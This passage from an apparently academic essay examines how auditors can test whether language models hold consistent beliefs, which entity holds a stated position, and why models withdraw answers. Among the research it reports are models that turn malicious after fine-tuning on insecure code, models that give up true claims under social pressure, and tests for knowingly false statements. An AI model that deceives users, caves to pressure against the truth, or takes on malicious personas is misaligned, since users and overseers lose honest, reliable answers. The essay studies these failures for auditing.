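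The equation also has to be simple, because an equation that is flexible enough could fit any set of answers. For example, thirteen yes-or-no answers can be stored as the binary digits of a single number between 0 and 1. A rule that read one digit per prompt would reproduce every answer, but it couldn't predict the answer to a new prompt. Smolin and Wilder tried a version with more flexible rising curves and another with two hidden numbers per case. Neither predicted noticeably better than the simple equation.

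### How well the number predicts

Smolin and Wilder fitted the equations on some of the cases and tested them on others. For a new patient, they estimated *z* from the model's three answers about probability and used it to predict the thirteen decisions. They also did this in reverse, predicting the answers about probability from the decisions.

Smolin and Wilder report two measures. Concordance is the share of pairs that the predictions put in the right order, counting only pairs of cases on which the model answered a prompt differently. Guessing scores 0.5. *R*² is the share of the variation in the answers that the predictions explain. Of the nine models they tested, the most capable ones had a concordance between 0.8 and 0.95 and an *R*² between 60 and 90 per cent. The weaker models did much worse, and their scores rest on fewer cases, because Smolin and Wilder kept only cases in which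 they could read all sixteen answers. For Llama 3.1 70B, this left 63 per cent of the Werewolf games.

This method avoids both flaws of agreement scores. The sixteen prompts don't have to mean the same thing, because the equations allow a model to accept a generous bet on a patient and refuse a less generous one. A model also gets no credit for a fixed habit, such as recommending screening for everybody, because *z* would have no differences between patients to predict.

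The equations had still seen examples of each kind of prompt before the test. In a stricter version, Smolin and Wilder used one α and one β for all the betting, cost and threshold prompts and put the instructed threshold τ into the equation:

logit Pr(*a* = 1 | *z*) = α + β[logit(*z*) − logit(τ)]

They fitted this on two of the three framings and predicted the third, did the same with the three domains, and then held out a framing and a domain together. For the most capable models, the predictions put nearly all pairs in the right order and explained about 60 to 80 per cent of the variation. Some of this success may come from τ, since any model that follows instructions will screen more patients at 5 per cent than at 33 per cent. Still, the less capable models had the same instructions, and the predictions for them were clearly worse.

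Asking sixteen questions about every case takes a lot of work, so Smolin and Wilder tested how well the answer to just one of them, the stated probability, worked as a predictor. For the best models, it gave more than 90 per cent of the predictive performance above chance that they got from the other answers combined. For weak models, it was much less predictive.

Smolin and Wilder also found a way to explain some apparent contradictions. Suppose a model says that a patient has a 60 per cent chance of being ill, but declines a bet that pays two to one. The bet is worth taking at any probability above 33 per cent, so the model should have accepted. But if the model always requires a probability of about 70 per cent to accept this kind of bet, one number still predicts both its estimates and its bets. Weaker models often needed a higher probability to bet than to make an equivalent decision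 that was worded differently. The strongest of the three models examined in this way, GPT-5.6 Terra, came closest to the thresholds in its instructions.

An ordinary risk calculator might also pass this test. If we connected a formula based on age and blood pressure to sixteen rules for answering, a single number would explain every answer. Smolin and Wilder accept that somebody could agree with all their results and still deny that models have beliefs. This is not much of a problem for an auditor who uses "belief" only for a state that explains and predicts outputs. She could fairly say that the calculator treats the patient as likely to be ill. The weaker models matter more to her, because their failures show that the test can rule a belief out.

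### Branches from one line of reasoning

The probability a model gives may depend on the reasoning it writes before answering, which may differ each time. To measure how much this matters, Smolin and Wilder asked two models, Gemma 3 12B and DeepSeek V3.2, to reason about a case without telling them to settle on a number. They sampled five pieces of reasoning for each case, then asked for a probability five times after each piece. With thirty cases in each domain, this gave 750 answers for each model and domain.

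About half of the variance in answers within a case was between the pieces of reasoning, so answers that followed the same piece tended to be closer than answers that followed different ones. If the estimates for one patient have a standard deviation of ten percentage points, for example, fixing the reasoning reduces it to about seven. The remaining variation comes from what the model adds after that reasoning.

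In a second experiment, the model answered all sixteen prompts after each piece of reasoning. Its answers after one piece predicted its other answers after the same piece better than they predicted answers after a different piece, sometimes by a wide margin. But predictions across different pieces were usually better than chance. So something stable across conversations shapes the model's answers, and the reasoning in each conversation shifts them.

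The result also fits what Tosato and colleagues found, since a model can give an answer with high confidence after writing its reasons and still give a different answer in the next run. An auditor could use the same method on answers about assisted dying. If fourteen of twenty answers favour legalisation, the conclusion may remain open until the final sentence. Or the opening lines may largely determine it, with seven in ten openings almost always leading to yes and the rest almost always leading to no. The endorsement rate is 70 per cent in both cases, but the auditor could predict the conclusion from the first paragraph only in the second case.

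### When choices do not match statements

Other researchers have found much less consistency, especially when they compared a model's statements with its later actions. In *Knowing What You Know Is Not Enough*, Pal, Kitanovski and colleagues (2025) asked seven models how likely various future events were, such as an AI company reaching $100 billion in revenue in 2027. They then showed the models the odds on a prediction market and told them to bet according to their beliefs. No model bet in line with its own estimates more than 79 per cent of the time, and the GPT models bet against theirs more often than not.

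Even if the models revised their estimates when they saw the odds, which would be reasonable, that doesn't explain the results. Suppose a model puts an event at 60 per cent and the market puts it at 80. "No" is then the better bet, because it costs less than it is worth by the model's estimate. If the model moves to 70 per cent after seeing the market's odds, "no" is still the better bet. Most of the models must also have understood the task, since six of the seven bet on the right side in every version of a warm-up with a fair coin.

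Pal and colleagues asked the models to bet under two different goals, and the directions of the bets under the two goals correlated at about 90 per cent. So the bets followed some pattern that the stated estimates did not reveal. Models that could look up answers to trivia questions did so only somewhat more often when they had low confidence. Stronger models were not reliably more consistent, and Gemini 2.5 Pro sometimes did worse than much smaller models.

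Part of the conflict with Smolin and Wilder arises because a model's bets can be predictable without being the best ones by its own estimates. A model that always demands long odds before it bets will score lower under Pal and colleagues' method, which compares each bet with the best one available. Smolin and Wilder's main equation gives that model a high threshold and still predicts its bets well. The models tested also differ. Pal and colleagues tested GPT-4o and others of its time, while Smolin and Wilder found that the effects of framing were largely absent in the strongest model they examined. Repeating the bets with newer models would help show whether this is a lasting trait.

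Yamin and colleagues looked for a subtler mismatch, in which a model's decisions reflect information that its stated probabilities leave out. If a stated probability contains everything a model has gathered about a patient, knowing the model's decision should not improve a prediction based on that probability. Suppose a model gives two groups of patients a 20 per cent chance of having a disease, but diagnoses it only in the first group. If the disease turns out to be more common in that group, the stated probabilities left something out. Yamin and colleagues tested four models on four medical tasks, asking for the probability and the decision in separate conversations. They found the mismatch in all sixteen combinations of model and task, though it was small for the stronger models. Adding the decisions to the stated probabilities cut the error in predicting who was ill by an average of about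 5 per cent for GPT-5 with high reasoning, compared with 15 per cent for Llama 4 Scout.

This failure is less damaging than it sounds. If a model's stated probability and its decision are both slightly noisy readings of some steadier state, the two together will predict the illness better than either one alone. When Smolin and Wilder estimated that state from all sixteen answers, the decisions of highly capable models added little information about the truth. An auditor who can collect several answers should therefore not base a claim about belief on one stated number.

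A model's reasons may be less reliable than its probabilities. In *Superficial Beliefs in LLM Decision-Making*, Freedman and Toni (2026) had models choose between pairs of options that scored low, medium or high on four attributes. In one version, the options were drugs scored on efficacy, adherence, safety and durability. From each model's choices, the researchers estimated how much weight it gave to each attribute. These weights predicted 80 per cent of its choices on new pairs. But when a model had to name the attribute that mattered most, it named the one with the greatest estimated influence only 61 per cent of the time.

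It is hard to say how bad 61 per cent is. The highest figure one could expect is about 80 per cent, because when the weights predict the wrong choice, they also point to an attribute that favours the option the model rejected. But only one or two attributes usually favour the chosen option, so if Freedman and Toni drew the levels evenly, a model that named one of these at random would be right about half the time or somewhat more. The models' explanations may therefore contain little information about what drove their choices, even though the choices were orderly. But the models almost never named an irrelevant attribute, the symmetry of the packaging, when Freedman and Toni substituted it for durability.

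A model's decisions can also change when its stated belief barely changes. *Calibrated Enough to Know, Not Calibrated to Act* (2026) describes agents that received fabricated but authoritative-looking evidence about events nobody could predict. Their stated probabilities moved by 3 points, while their decisions moved by 48. In Smolin and Wilder's terms, the evidence seems to have lowered the threshold for acting and left *z* almost unchanged. *Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?* (2026) reports a related failure. Models gave useful estimates of their own confidence but kept answering when heavy penalties for wrong answers made it better to abstain. A number that predicts a model's choices under one set of conditions may therefore stop predicting them when an operator connects the model to a dashboard or a search engine.

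### From kidney disease to assisted dying

All of Smolin and Wilder's cases concern a fact with two possible values, such as whether a patient has kidney disease. They acknowledge that such problems are a small part of what people use models for. In Output F, a model advised a legislator on four bills about end-of-life care and ranked the bill to legalise assisted dying last. This output differs from their cases in ways that make their method hard to apply.

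The first difficulty is knowing the slope, meaning how a model's answer should change with its position. A bet on kidney disease has stated payoffs, so we know that a model should be readier to accept if it thinks the patient is ill. The legislator did not say what she wanted from a bill. A model that strongly favoured legalisation might rank even a well-drafted bill last because the bill had no chance of passing and would use up time that another bill needed. Before the auditor can treat the ranking as evidence of opposition, she has to decide what a supporter would have answered, which the prompt does not specify.

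One number may also be too few to describe a person's view of assisted dying, which can combine respect for a patient's choice, fear that relatives will pressure old people, and doubts about whether doctors can judge how long someone has left to live. Two people who support legalisation equally strongly may weigh these differently and rank the same bills in different orders. The auditor could allow several hidden numbers, but each one makes the equations more flexible, and since four bills have only 24 possible orders, she would soon be able to explain any ranking she found.

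She would also need many more cases. Smolin and Wilder could estimate their equations because a model rates some patients as much more likely to be ill than others, whereas "Should assisted dying be legal?" is a single case. To follow their design, the auditor could write several hundred bills that differ in who qualifies, how many doctors must agree and how long the patient has to wait. She could then ask the model whether it would vote for each bill, how it would grade it, whether it would advise a colleague to support it and which of two bills it prefers. Here *z* would stand for how acceptable the model finds a bill. Freedman and Toni's method would also work here, since it estimates a separate weight for each feature and doesn't require a fact to check the answers against. The auditor could use those weights to predict where the model would rank the legislator's four bills, and F would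 surprise her only if the prediction failed.

We should probably expect weaker results on political questions than on kidney disease. Chat models in Moore and colleagues' study were less consistent on controversial topics, and the models Nair and Wang tested were less consistent on public issues than on everyday dilemmas. Those models are older or smaller than the best ones Smolin and Wilder tested, so the gap may have narrowed. But models also often decline to take sides on political questions, a difficulty that better reasoning does not remove. An auditor who drops the refusals, as Smolin and Wilder dropped cases with unreadable answers, will be left with only the prompts the model was willing to answer.

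## Who holds the position: the model, the conversation or the persona

Even if one number predicts how a model will answer sixteen questions about a patient, the belief it seems to represent may belong to something other than the model. Output A, in which a chat assistant supports assisted dying, and output D, in which the same model opposes it as a hospice chaplain, contradict each other only if both positions belong to the same holder. Chat windows encourage us to assume that they do. As *We Built a Mirror and Mistook It for a Mind* (2026) points out, the user sees one name and reads one "I", but the system may combine several model calls, retrieved memories, safety filters, search tools and software that coordinates them.

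### Quasi-belief

Discussions of who holds a belief often stall on whether models have beliefs at all. The philosopher David Chalmers sets that question aside in *What We Talk to When We Talk to Language Models* by describing the systems we chat with as quasi-agents that have quasi-beliefs. A system quasi-believes *p* if an observer can interpret its behaviour, using an appropriate scheme of interpretation, as that of something that believes *p*. Philosophers called interpretivists offer the same condition as a theory of what belief is, but Chalmers uses it only to define a new word. Someone who thinks that models believe nothing can therefore still agree that a model quasi-believes that Paris is in France.

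Chalmers admits that very simple systems can have quasi-beliefs. Even a robot vacuum cleaner with a map quasi-believes that the flat has a certain shape. Congdon (2025), in *On and Contra Chalmers on LLM Interlocutors*, objects that a model's quasi-beliefs reverse as soon as you tell it to play a villain, and he doubts that anything so easily reversed is a psychological state. But the quasi-beliefs have reversed only if the assistant and the villain are the same holder, because two different holders can disagree without either one changing its quasi-beliefs.

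### The model, the machine and the thread

Beckmann and Butlin (2026), in *Where is the Mind?*, list what Chalmers wants from a conversational partner. It should be a single system that takes part in the conversation and lasts through it, and its quasi-beliefs should be coherent and match the ones it appears to have.

The trained model is the obvious candidate, because it is what the developer names, tests and sells. Chalmers objects that a model is an abstract function, that it doesn't change during a conversation, and that it behaves so differently in different contexts that no one set of beliefs fits it. An auditor should care most about the last objection, which may be stronger on some topics than on others. Smolin and Wilder could often predict a capable model's answers about kidney disease from its answers in other conversations. If the same model argues for assisted dying in one conversation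 and against it in the next, it may be coherent enough to hold a position on kidney disease but not on assisted dying.

The hardware has a physical location and does the computing, but if it held the position, whether two outputs contradicted each other would depend on how the company had divided the work among its machines. One chip often handles many conversations at once, and a company may process one message in New York, the next in Texas and a third in California.

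Chalmers therefore chooses a virtual entity called a thread, a series of processing steps in which each step receives the record of the conversation from the one before. A thread can move between machines, and it survives a change of model, such as when a service passes a hard question to a slower reasoning model. Congdon suggests a harder case, in which two companies' models take turns supplying each word piece. He expects the text would still make sense, though he hasn't tried it, and he doubts any continuous thread would be responsible for it.

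### Birch's objection

The philosopher Jonathan Birch argues in *AI consciousness* (2025) that users who sense a companion throughout a conversation are under an illusion. He says each step is processed separately, perhaps in Vancouver, then Virginia, then Texas, and only the written record connects them. He compares this to a patient seeing a different doctor at every appointment, even if each doctor has read full notes of the earlier ones.

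In *Chuck, Wilson and the emergence of artificial minds in human-AI conversations*, Keeling and Street (2026) reply that the comparison would be closer if the second doctor were an exact duplicate of the first, with the same memories and dispositions. We might then accept that the second doctor continues the first one's mental life, and two runs of one model are duplicates of this kind. They concede that this reply doesn't cover conversations that switch from one model to another.

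Birch's objection is also less of a problem for commitments than for beliefs. If the notes show that the first doctor promised a referral, the patient can hold the practice to it, whichever doctor she sees next. A conversation can likewise have one commitment store even if no lasting mind takes part in it, provided that somebody, such as the company, takes responsibility for its contents.

### What attention carries forward

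Beckmann and Butlin answer Birch by looking at how models work. A model passes each word piece through a stack of layers. In each layer, components called attention heads compute two lists of numbers for that piece: a key, which indicates what kind of information is there, and a value, which contains the information. The software saves both. When the model processes a later piece, each head computes a query, compares it with the saved keys and draws mainly on the values whose keys match best. The later step can therefore use the results of earlier processing as well as the earlier words.

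By their count, the 101st word piece in Llama 3 70B can draw on 64,000 of these links (8 heads × 80 layers × 100 earlier positions), each carrying 128 numbers. Some links seem to carry something like an intention. When researchers asked Claude for a line to rhyme with "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", it wrote "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". A pattern of activity that stood for "rabbit" appeared before Claude wrote the first word of that line.

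Beckmann and Butlin think these links also count against Chalmers's threads. One model cannot use another's keys and values. If the service switched models after "His hunger", the new model would have to reread the transcript and make its own plan, and might end the line with "habit". They conclude that such a conversation has two minds in succession. When the same model moves to another server, it usually has to reread the transcript too, but it arrives at almost the same keys and values, so they think the same holder can continue. Their candidate for the holder is the instance, which is one model running on one conversation.

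The point about rereading weakens their reply to Birch. If a model can rebuild its keys and values from the transcript, the links carry nothing that the transcript and the model don't already determine. Birch was roughly right about what passes from one step to the next, though he may have underestimated how much the right model can recover from it. An auditor can therefore recreate the state in which the model produced an answer, but she needs the same version of the model as well as the full context.

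### Persona vectors

A user can sometimes push an instance into a different character partway through a conversation. Beckmann and Butlin therefore consider whether the position might be held by a persona, a stable character that a model can take on again in other conversations. They need evidence that personas are more than a loose way of describing outputs, and they organise it around three hypotheses.

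Beckmann and Butlin start with the hypothesis that simple internal switches control a model's character. At any moment, a model's internal activity is a long list of numbers, and a persona vector is a pattern of changes to those numbers that corresponds to a trait. Researchers came across these vectors after they trained GPT-4o on 6,000 examples of insecure code. The model began to give malicious answers about unrelated subjects, while models trained on secure code did not. Several teams then found a vector behind the change. Adding it to a model's activity made the answers malicious, and subtracting it suppressed them. In one experiment of this kind, the model chose Hitler as a dinner guest, which it could hardly have learned from insecure code. Beckmann and Butlin infer that the model could already produce malicious answers on many subjects, and that the training switched them on together.

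Their next hypothesis is that a few dimensions account for most of the differences between characters. Lu and colleagues (2026) had three models play 275 characters, from analyst to ghost, and recorded the models' internal activity. Four dimensions captured 70 per cent of the variation in Gemma 2 27B, but it took nineteen in Llama 3.3 70B. The most important dimension ran from teachers and librarians at one end to ghosts and demons at the other.

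The last hypothesis, that models settle into distinct regions with boundaries between them, has the least support. Models trained on bad medical advice and on dangerous sports ended up in much the same malicious region, and a model that enters this region during a conversation is hard to steer back. Lu and colleagues also recorded a conversation in which a model drifted from the usual assistant towards a character who claimed to be conscious, a kind of character Chalmers calls Aura, after the names users give it. When they held the model's activity near the assistant end, Aura did not appear. These results suggest that some regions are easy to reach or hard to leave, but they don't show where the boundaries between them lie.

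Beckmann and Butlin added an experiment with the model Qwen 3 32B. They took a conversation in which the model had taken on the persona Aura and edited the saved keys and values for its earlier replies, without changing the text. They then asked "who are you?" ten times. The model called itself a "ghost in the machine" every time with the unedited keys and values, and a language model every time with the edited ones. So a persona seems to persist partly because the model draws on traces of it in its earlier replies. The experiment covered one model and one conversation, and they describe the result as preliminary.

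### One conversation or many

If personas matter, the holder could be a persona within one conversation. On this view, when the assistant drifts into the persona Aura, the holder changes. One objection is that people survive drastic changes of character. After an iron rod went through the railway worker Phineas Gage's brain, people who knew him said that he was "no longer Gage", but we still think of him as one man. Beckmann and Butlin answer that this may be because he kept the same body, and a model has no close equivalent to a body. They find it harder to answer the objection that Aura can use everything the assistant worked out earlier in the conversation, which would mean that a new holder starts with another holder's memories.

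The holder could instead be a persona across conversations, meaning the mechanisms in the model that produce a given character wherever it appears. Suppose a user loses her account, starts again and coaxes back Aura, the persona she used to talk to. On this view, she has found the same Aura. The main objection is that nothing connects the two appearances, since the new Aura doesn't remember her. Aura might also believe *p* in one conversation and not-*p* in another because different users told it opposite things. Beckmann and Butlin think this is no stranger than a person believing different things at different times, because what Aura was told in each conversation explains what it believes there.

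Their answer is more convincing for beliefs than for commitments. A person who changes her mind can go back to the people she told and correct herself. But when one branch withdraws a claim, the withdrawal doesn't reach the other branches, which go on repeating the claim to their own users.

### A character in the dialogue

Keeling and Street think that the holder of a position is a character, a pattern in the exchange between the user and the model, and that it is a mistake to look for the holder inside the model. In their view, a character is real if attributing beliefs and desires to it is the best way to predict the conversation. A character exists only while a conversation brings it out, but it can survive a change of model if the new model can continue it.

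Keeling and Street compare this with a game of Dungeons & Dragons in which Roberta plays a ruthless queen and Callum plays a bard. Callum can predict the game equally well by asking what the queen wants or by asking what Roberta wants and how she thinks the queen behaves. Only the second explanation still works when Roberta steps out of the game to discuss the rules. It also requires fewer minds, so the queen has none of her own. Keeling and Street argue that a chatbot's character is different because there is no Roberta behind it. Several models may contribute to one character, and outside ordinary dialogue a trained model doesn't behave like something with beliefs. The character is also more than the user's projection, unlike Wilson, the volleyball that a castaway befriends in the film *Cast Away*. A chatbot's replies can prove a theory about its character wrong, whereas nothing could test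 a theory about Wilson.

The argument works better for the assistant than for the chaplain. If the user tells the model to drop the role, the assistant will probably come back, discuss how the scene went and offer to continue. Roberta behaves the same way, and Keeling and Street treat such behaviour as a reason to attribute the mind to her rather than to the queen. They also accept that a thin role, such as "You are a pirate", may not have enough psychology to count as a character.

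### Where the views part

The disagreements are easier to see if we set out Beckmann and Butlin's reasoning as six claims:

1. What makes something a holder is a pattern of activity, whichever machines carry it out. Anyone who identifies the holder with the hardware rejects this.
2. Attention connects the steps of a conversation closely enough for them to have one holder. Birch rejects this.
3. A change of model breaks the connection and ends the holder. Chalmers thinks that the shared record is enough, and Keeling and Street think that a similar model can continue the character.
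4. Some personas are stable, distinct and supported by their own mechanisms. People who see a model as a simulator of countless passing characters reject this.
5. A change of persona is a change of holder. Someone who thinks the holder is the instance will say that one holder has changed its character, as Gage did.
6. A persona can be a single holder even though no memory connects its appearances. Anyone who thinks that a holder needs continuous memory rejects this.

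Beckmann and Butlin accept the first three, regard the fourth as promising and leave the last two open. Someone who treats the whole trained model as the holder agrees that memory is unnecessary, but sees no reason to divide the model by persona. She must then explain why a single holder gives such different answers.

### One holder with fragmented beliefs

David Lewis offered an explanation of this kind for people in *Logic for Equivocators* (1982). He had once believed that Nassau Street in Princeton ran roughly east–west, that the nearby railway ran roughly north–south, and that the two were roughly parallel. He used different beliefs on different occasions and never all three at once. Lewis concluded that his beliefs were in fragments, though he was only one believer. Adam Elga and Agustín Rayo have developed the idea by asking what information a person can use for a given task. For example,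 most people struggle to name an English word that ends in "mt", but immediately say yes when asked whether "dreamt" does.

On this account, the request to play a chaplain is a task that makes some information easier to use (such as what the dying say to clergy) and other information harder to use. A and D have the same holder and conflict as Lewis's beliefs did.

An auditor can test whether a model has fragmented beliefs or several holders by giving it, in one conversation, the considerations it used in another. Lewis corrected his beliefs for good once he noticed the conflict, but a chatbot without memory loses the correction when the conversation ends, so the auditor has to supply the missing information. If the chaplain opposes legalisation because he isn't using the considerations in A, then presenting them should move his answer towards A's, much as mentioning "dreamt" does. If he grants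 all of them and still gives more weight to the sanctity of life, the difference is one of values, and it is more natural to speak of two holders. The auditor would also have to give him some equally long but poor arguments for comparison, because many models give way to almost anything a user says.

Some evidence from inside the networks points towards several holders, at least for deep changes of persona. Gilg and colleagues (2026) found a direction in a model's activity that tracks how much the model prefers a task. Activity along this direction was strong for creative writing and weak for writing a phishing email in the default assistant, but strong for phishing in the malicious persona. Better access to information would not explain that change. Lampinen and colleagues (2026) found that a direction separating true claims from false ones also depends on the persona, which fits either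 account. But when Sturgeon and colleagues (2026) had models play historical figures, the models' representations of truth stayed largely intact even in convincing performances. Beckmann and Butlin infer that such roles are shallow profiles on top of a persona. If the chaplain is a role of this kind, the assistant is playing him, and he is neither a fragment nor a second holder.

*The artificial self* (Douglas and colleagues, 2026) explores several conceptions a model could have of its own identity and their consequences for safety. Asking a model who it is cannot settle who holds the position, since Qwen's answer changed completely when Beckmann and Butlin edited its stored activity. The answer might still help an auditor predict behaviour. Suppose a user pastes in a promise the assistant made in an earlier conversation. A model that identifies with the assistant everywhere may be readier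 to honour the promise than one that identifies only with the current conversation.

### The chaplain and the assistant

The table applies each view to A and D, which come from separate conversations. The last column shows what would change if the user had asked for the chaplain later in the same conversation as A. It assumes that both outputs concern the same law and that D commits its holder to something.

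| Holder | Do A and D contradict each other? | If they were in one conversation |
|---|---|---|
| Trained model | Yes | Yes |
| Hardware | Only if the same machines ran both | Only if the same machines ran both |
| Thread | No | Yes |
| Instance | No | Yes, unless the service changed models in between |
| Persona within one conversation | No | Yes, if the chaplain is only a role |
| Persona across conversations | Yes, if the chaplain is only a role | Yes, if the chaplain is only a role |
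| Character in the dialogue | No | No, if the chaplain replaced the assistant |
| One holder with fragmented beliefs | Yes | Yes |

The evidence about roles makes it harder to maintain the common defence that D was the chaplain's opinion and not the assistant's. If the assistant was playing the chaplain, there was no separate chaplain to hold that opinion. A developer would have to argue instead that D committed nobody to anything, as an actor's lines don't commit her. Whether role-play excuses a false statement is a separate question.

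### Which holder for which question

For product liability, the most useful unit is the trained model together with the instructions and filters that the company supplied. In the earlier case of the customer's medical details, if commitments belong to an instance, the one that made Monday's promise did not break it, because it took no part in Thursday's conversation. The company can still be responsible, since its product told her one thing and did another.

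The thread is the best unit for judging whether a service has been honest with one user. She reads a single conversation and may have no way of knowing that the service switched to a cheaper model after her third question. If the new model's answers contradict the old one's, she deserves an explanation. The thread would still be the better unit for this purpose even if Beckmann and Butlin are right that the conversation contained two minds.

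An auditor who wants to predict new conversations needs something that recurs in them, and neither a thread nor an instance does. The persona across conversations is a good choice if most users will meet the default assistant. It should also predict better than a list of the assistant's usual goals when a long, intimate conversation drifts towards Aura, which can happen without anyone explicitly asking for Aura. But the auditor would have to estimate how often this drift happens, and a persona with a stable character need not have a stable opinion on every subject. If the default assistant favours assisted dying in fourteen answers out of twenty, knowing that this persona is answering doesn't improve her prediction of the next answer.

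## When a later answer contradicts an earlier one

Output E comes from the same conversation as A, so on almost every view of who holds a position, the same holder first supported assisted dying and later withdrew that support. The withdrawal removes the commitment from the commitment store, whatever the reason for it. But an auditor who wants to know what the model will say tomorrow, or whether it misled anyone, also needs to know why it withdrew its support.

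The contradiction has at least five possible explanations. The user's objection may have given the model a reason to change its answer. The model may have yielded simply because the user objected, whatever the objection said. It may have said something it believed was false, in A or in E. It may have been playing a role, for example if it took the objection as an invitation to a practice debate. Or it may never have had a settled position, in which case A and E are different samples of the answers it could give. More than one of these can be true, since a model with no settled position may also yield easily.

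### Replaying the objection

An auditor can copy the conversation up to A and continue it in different ways. If the user had objected that doctors often misjudge how long a patient has left to live, the auditor could replace that objection with a polite request to restate the view, a bare "I disagree", or a poor argument of the same length. She could also ask the original question in new conversations. For each of these, the table gives an invented count of the outputs, out of twenty runs, that do not support legalisation.

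| What the auditor runs | If the model revised for a reason | If it yielded to pressure | If it had no settled position |
|---|---|---|---|
| The original question in a new conversation | 0 | 0 | 9 |
| A, then a request to restate the view | 0 | 0 | 8 |
| A, then "I disagree" | 1 | 17 | 9 |
| A, then a poor argument | 2 | 18 | 8 |
| A, then the real objection | 17 | 18 | 9 |

Real results would be harder to interpret. A model tends to stick to an answer already in its context, so an unsettled model might restate A every time. The new conversations are therefore the better test of whether it had a position. Someone also has to decide which arguments are poor. *When Should Models Change Their Minds?* (Xu, Xu and colleagues, 2026) points out that some of the information a model receives should change its beliefs and some should not. People disagree about which information should change a model's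 beliefs on assisted dying. The auditor can partly avoid this problem by also starting from an output that opposes legalisation and objecting to that, because a model that yields to pressure will give way in both directions.

The model's confidence is also useful evidence. *Do Large Language Models Defend Their Beliefs Consistently?* proposes that a model may be as stubborn or as deferential as its users like, but on average should not defer more often when it is more confident. If a model mostly withdraws answers that already vary when the auditor regenerates them, she can attribute many of the withdrawals to unsettled positions. If it is just as likely to withdraw answers that stay the same each time, yielding to the user is the better explanation.

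She can also make irrelevant changes to the context, such as putting a paragraph about the history of hospices before the question. Wu, Jiang and Aragam (2026), in *Is This Your Final Answer?*, tested 26 models with such changes and found that answers that shifted less were more likely to be correct. Nobody can mark an answer on assisted dying as correct, but one that changes because of an irrelevant paragraph was probably not settled.

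### Questions to ask after the withdrawal

Replaying the objection doesn't show whether the model meant what it said in E. To find out, the auditor can continue the conversation with a question whose answer depends on the position. She might say that her cousin sits on a hospital ethics committee and ask what he should recommend. If the advice assumes that A was right, the model withdrew A only in words.

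*When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?* (2026) uses follow-up questions of this kind. A judge model decides whether the reply fits the earlier claim, contradicts it, hedges or makes no sense. A contradiction is good evidence that the model did not believe the claim, but a reply that fits is weaker evidence that it did, since a model that plays a role well will also stay consistent. The auditor should therefore tell the model to drop any role. If it then returns to A and describes the exchange as a debating exercise, it was probably playing a part.

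Knowingly false statements are harder to identify. *Confidently Deceptive* (2026) describes a test in which a model rates its own earlier answer in a fresh context that contains only the question and the final answer, with no system prompt, role or earlier reasoning. The model states the probability that the answer is correct, and the researchers separately measure the probability it assigns to "yes" when asked whether the answer is correct. Suppose that in E the model also conceded that Dutch law contains no safeguards. If it gives this claim a probability of 5 per cent in a fresh context, it conceded a claim that it rejects elsewhere.

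But a model that merely yielded would also give the claim a low rating once the user was gone. To call the concession a lie, the auditor would have to show that the model still rated the claim as false when it conceded, and that it meant the user to believe the concession.

### Five propositions that should not change

A contradiction is easier to interpret when nobody doubts which answer is right. In *Do LLMs have core beliefs?*, Sokol, Ganapini and Chawla (2026) tested five well-established propositions: the Earth is round, the Apollo astronauts landed on the Moon, Madrid is the capital of Spain, evolution is true, and 2 + 2 = 4. They chose these because many other beliefs depend on them, though fewer depend on the one about Madrid than on arithmetic. A person who cannot answer a clever argument against such a belief would normally keep the belief and assume the argument is faulty. Sokol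 and colleagues wanted to know whether models do the same.

In the experiment, each model faced social pressure and general doubts about its knowledge, but no evidence against the proposition itself. Endorsing the false claim or openly suspending judgement counted as capitulation. Admitting uncertainty while still affirming the truth did not.

All eight models from October 2025, including GPT-4o, Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, eventually capitulated under social pressure alone, typically within three to eight turns. In February 2026, Sokol and colleagues tested eight successors, including GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3 Pro. Some of these resisted the social pressure by pointing out the contradictions the user was trying to create, and let the conversation fail rather than accept the falsehood. Even so, Sokol and colleagues found a way to make every model capitulate, often by raising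 general doubts about what a model can know.

They conclude only that the five propositions were not reliably protected under these conditions, not that models have no core beliefs. They ran each combination of model and proposition five times and counted a single capitulation as a failure, so this measure does not distinguish a model that capitulated once from one that capitulated every time. They did not run the same conversations with people, and their results do not show whether the models would have given up less important beliefs faster. The paper describes conversations both as stopping when the model capitulates and as always running for twenty turns, so it is unclear how often models went back to the truth.

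The researchers offered no evidence against the propositions, so the models were not revising their answers because of new facts. Sokol and colleagues think the models responded to arguments, since they held out while they had a rebuttal and withdrew their answers when they had none left. If so, they revised for a bad reason, because the argument that a model cannot check its training data applies to every claim the model makes. It supports a flat Earth no more than a round one.

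Role-play is harder to exclude. The researchers told the models not to treat the false claims as hypothetical and did not count answers marked as pretence, but they accept that a model may have played along without saying so. It could help to ask a practical question, such as how long a flight from Santiago to Sydney takes. The usual flat-Earth map puts the two cities more than twice as far apart as they really are, so a model that gives the real flight time just after declaring the Earth flat has not carried the claim over into its other answers.

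### Scoring how long an answer lasts

In *Firm or Fickle?*, Li, Miao and colleagues (2025) measured how well models keep a correct answer when a user challenges it. They gave six models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, multiple-choice questions with definite answers, then challenged only the correct answers, up to eight times each. Some challenges were as mild as "Are you sure?", and others were rude, suggested a wrong answer or claimed expert knowledge.

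Average accuracy over the follow-ups does not show when a model gave way. Li and colleagues therefore proposed a score called position-weighted consistency:

PWC = *s*₀ + *s*₁γ + *s*₂γ² + …, with 0 < γ < ½

Each *s* is 1 if the model still gives the correct answer in that round and 0 otherwise. The weights shrink each round, so early failures lower the score more. The following example has four follow-ups and γ = 0.4.

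| Answers after the four follow-ups | Average accuracy | PWC |
|---|---|---|
| Right, right, right, wrong | 75% | 1 + 0.4 + 0.16 = 1.56 |
| Wrong, right, right, right | 75% | 0.4 + 0.16 + 0.064 = 0.62 |
| Right, wrong, wrong, wrong | 25% | 1.00 |

The score separates the two models with the same average, but it also ranks the model that was right only once above the one that slipped once and recovered. This always happens when γ is below ½, because all the later rounds together then carry less weight than the first. The ranking makes sense for a patient who asks "Are you sure?" once and acts on the reply, but much less for somebody who reads to the end of the conversation.

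In the experiments, Claude 3.5 Sonnet had the highest initial accuracy, at 85 per cent, but its average accuracy after the follow-ups was 63 per cent. GPT-4o was steadier, going from 78 to 71 per cent, and had the highest PWC, at 1.69. Gemini 1.5 Flash had the lowest PWC, at 1.25. Repeating one objection had little effect on accuracy, but a mixture of different objections reduced it more, especially for Claude and Qwen.

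Li and colleagues then added the model's confidence in each earlier answer to the conversation, which raised GPT-4o's average accuracy from 71 to 75 per cent. Models may yield partly because the transcript includes their earlier answers but not their confidence in them.

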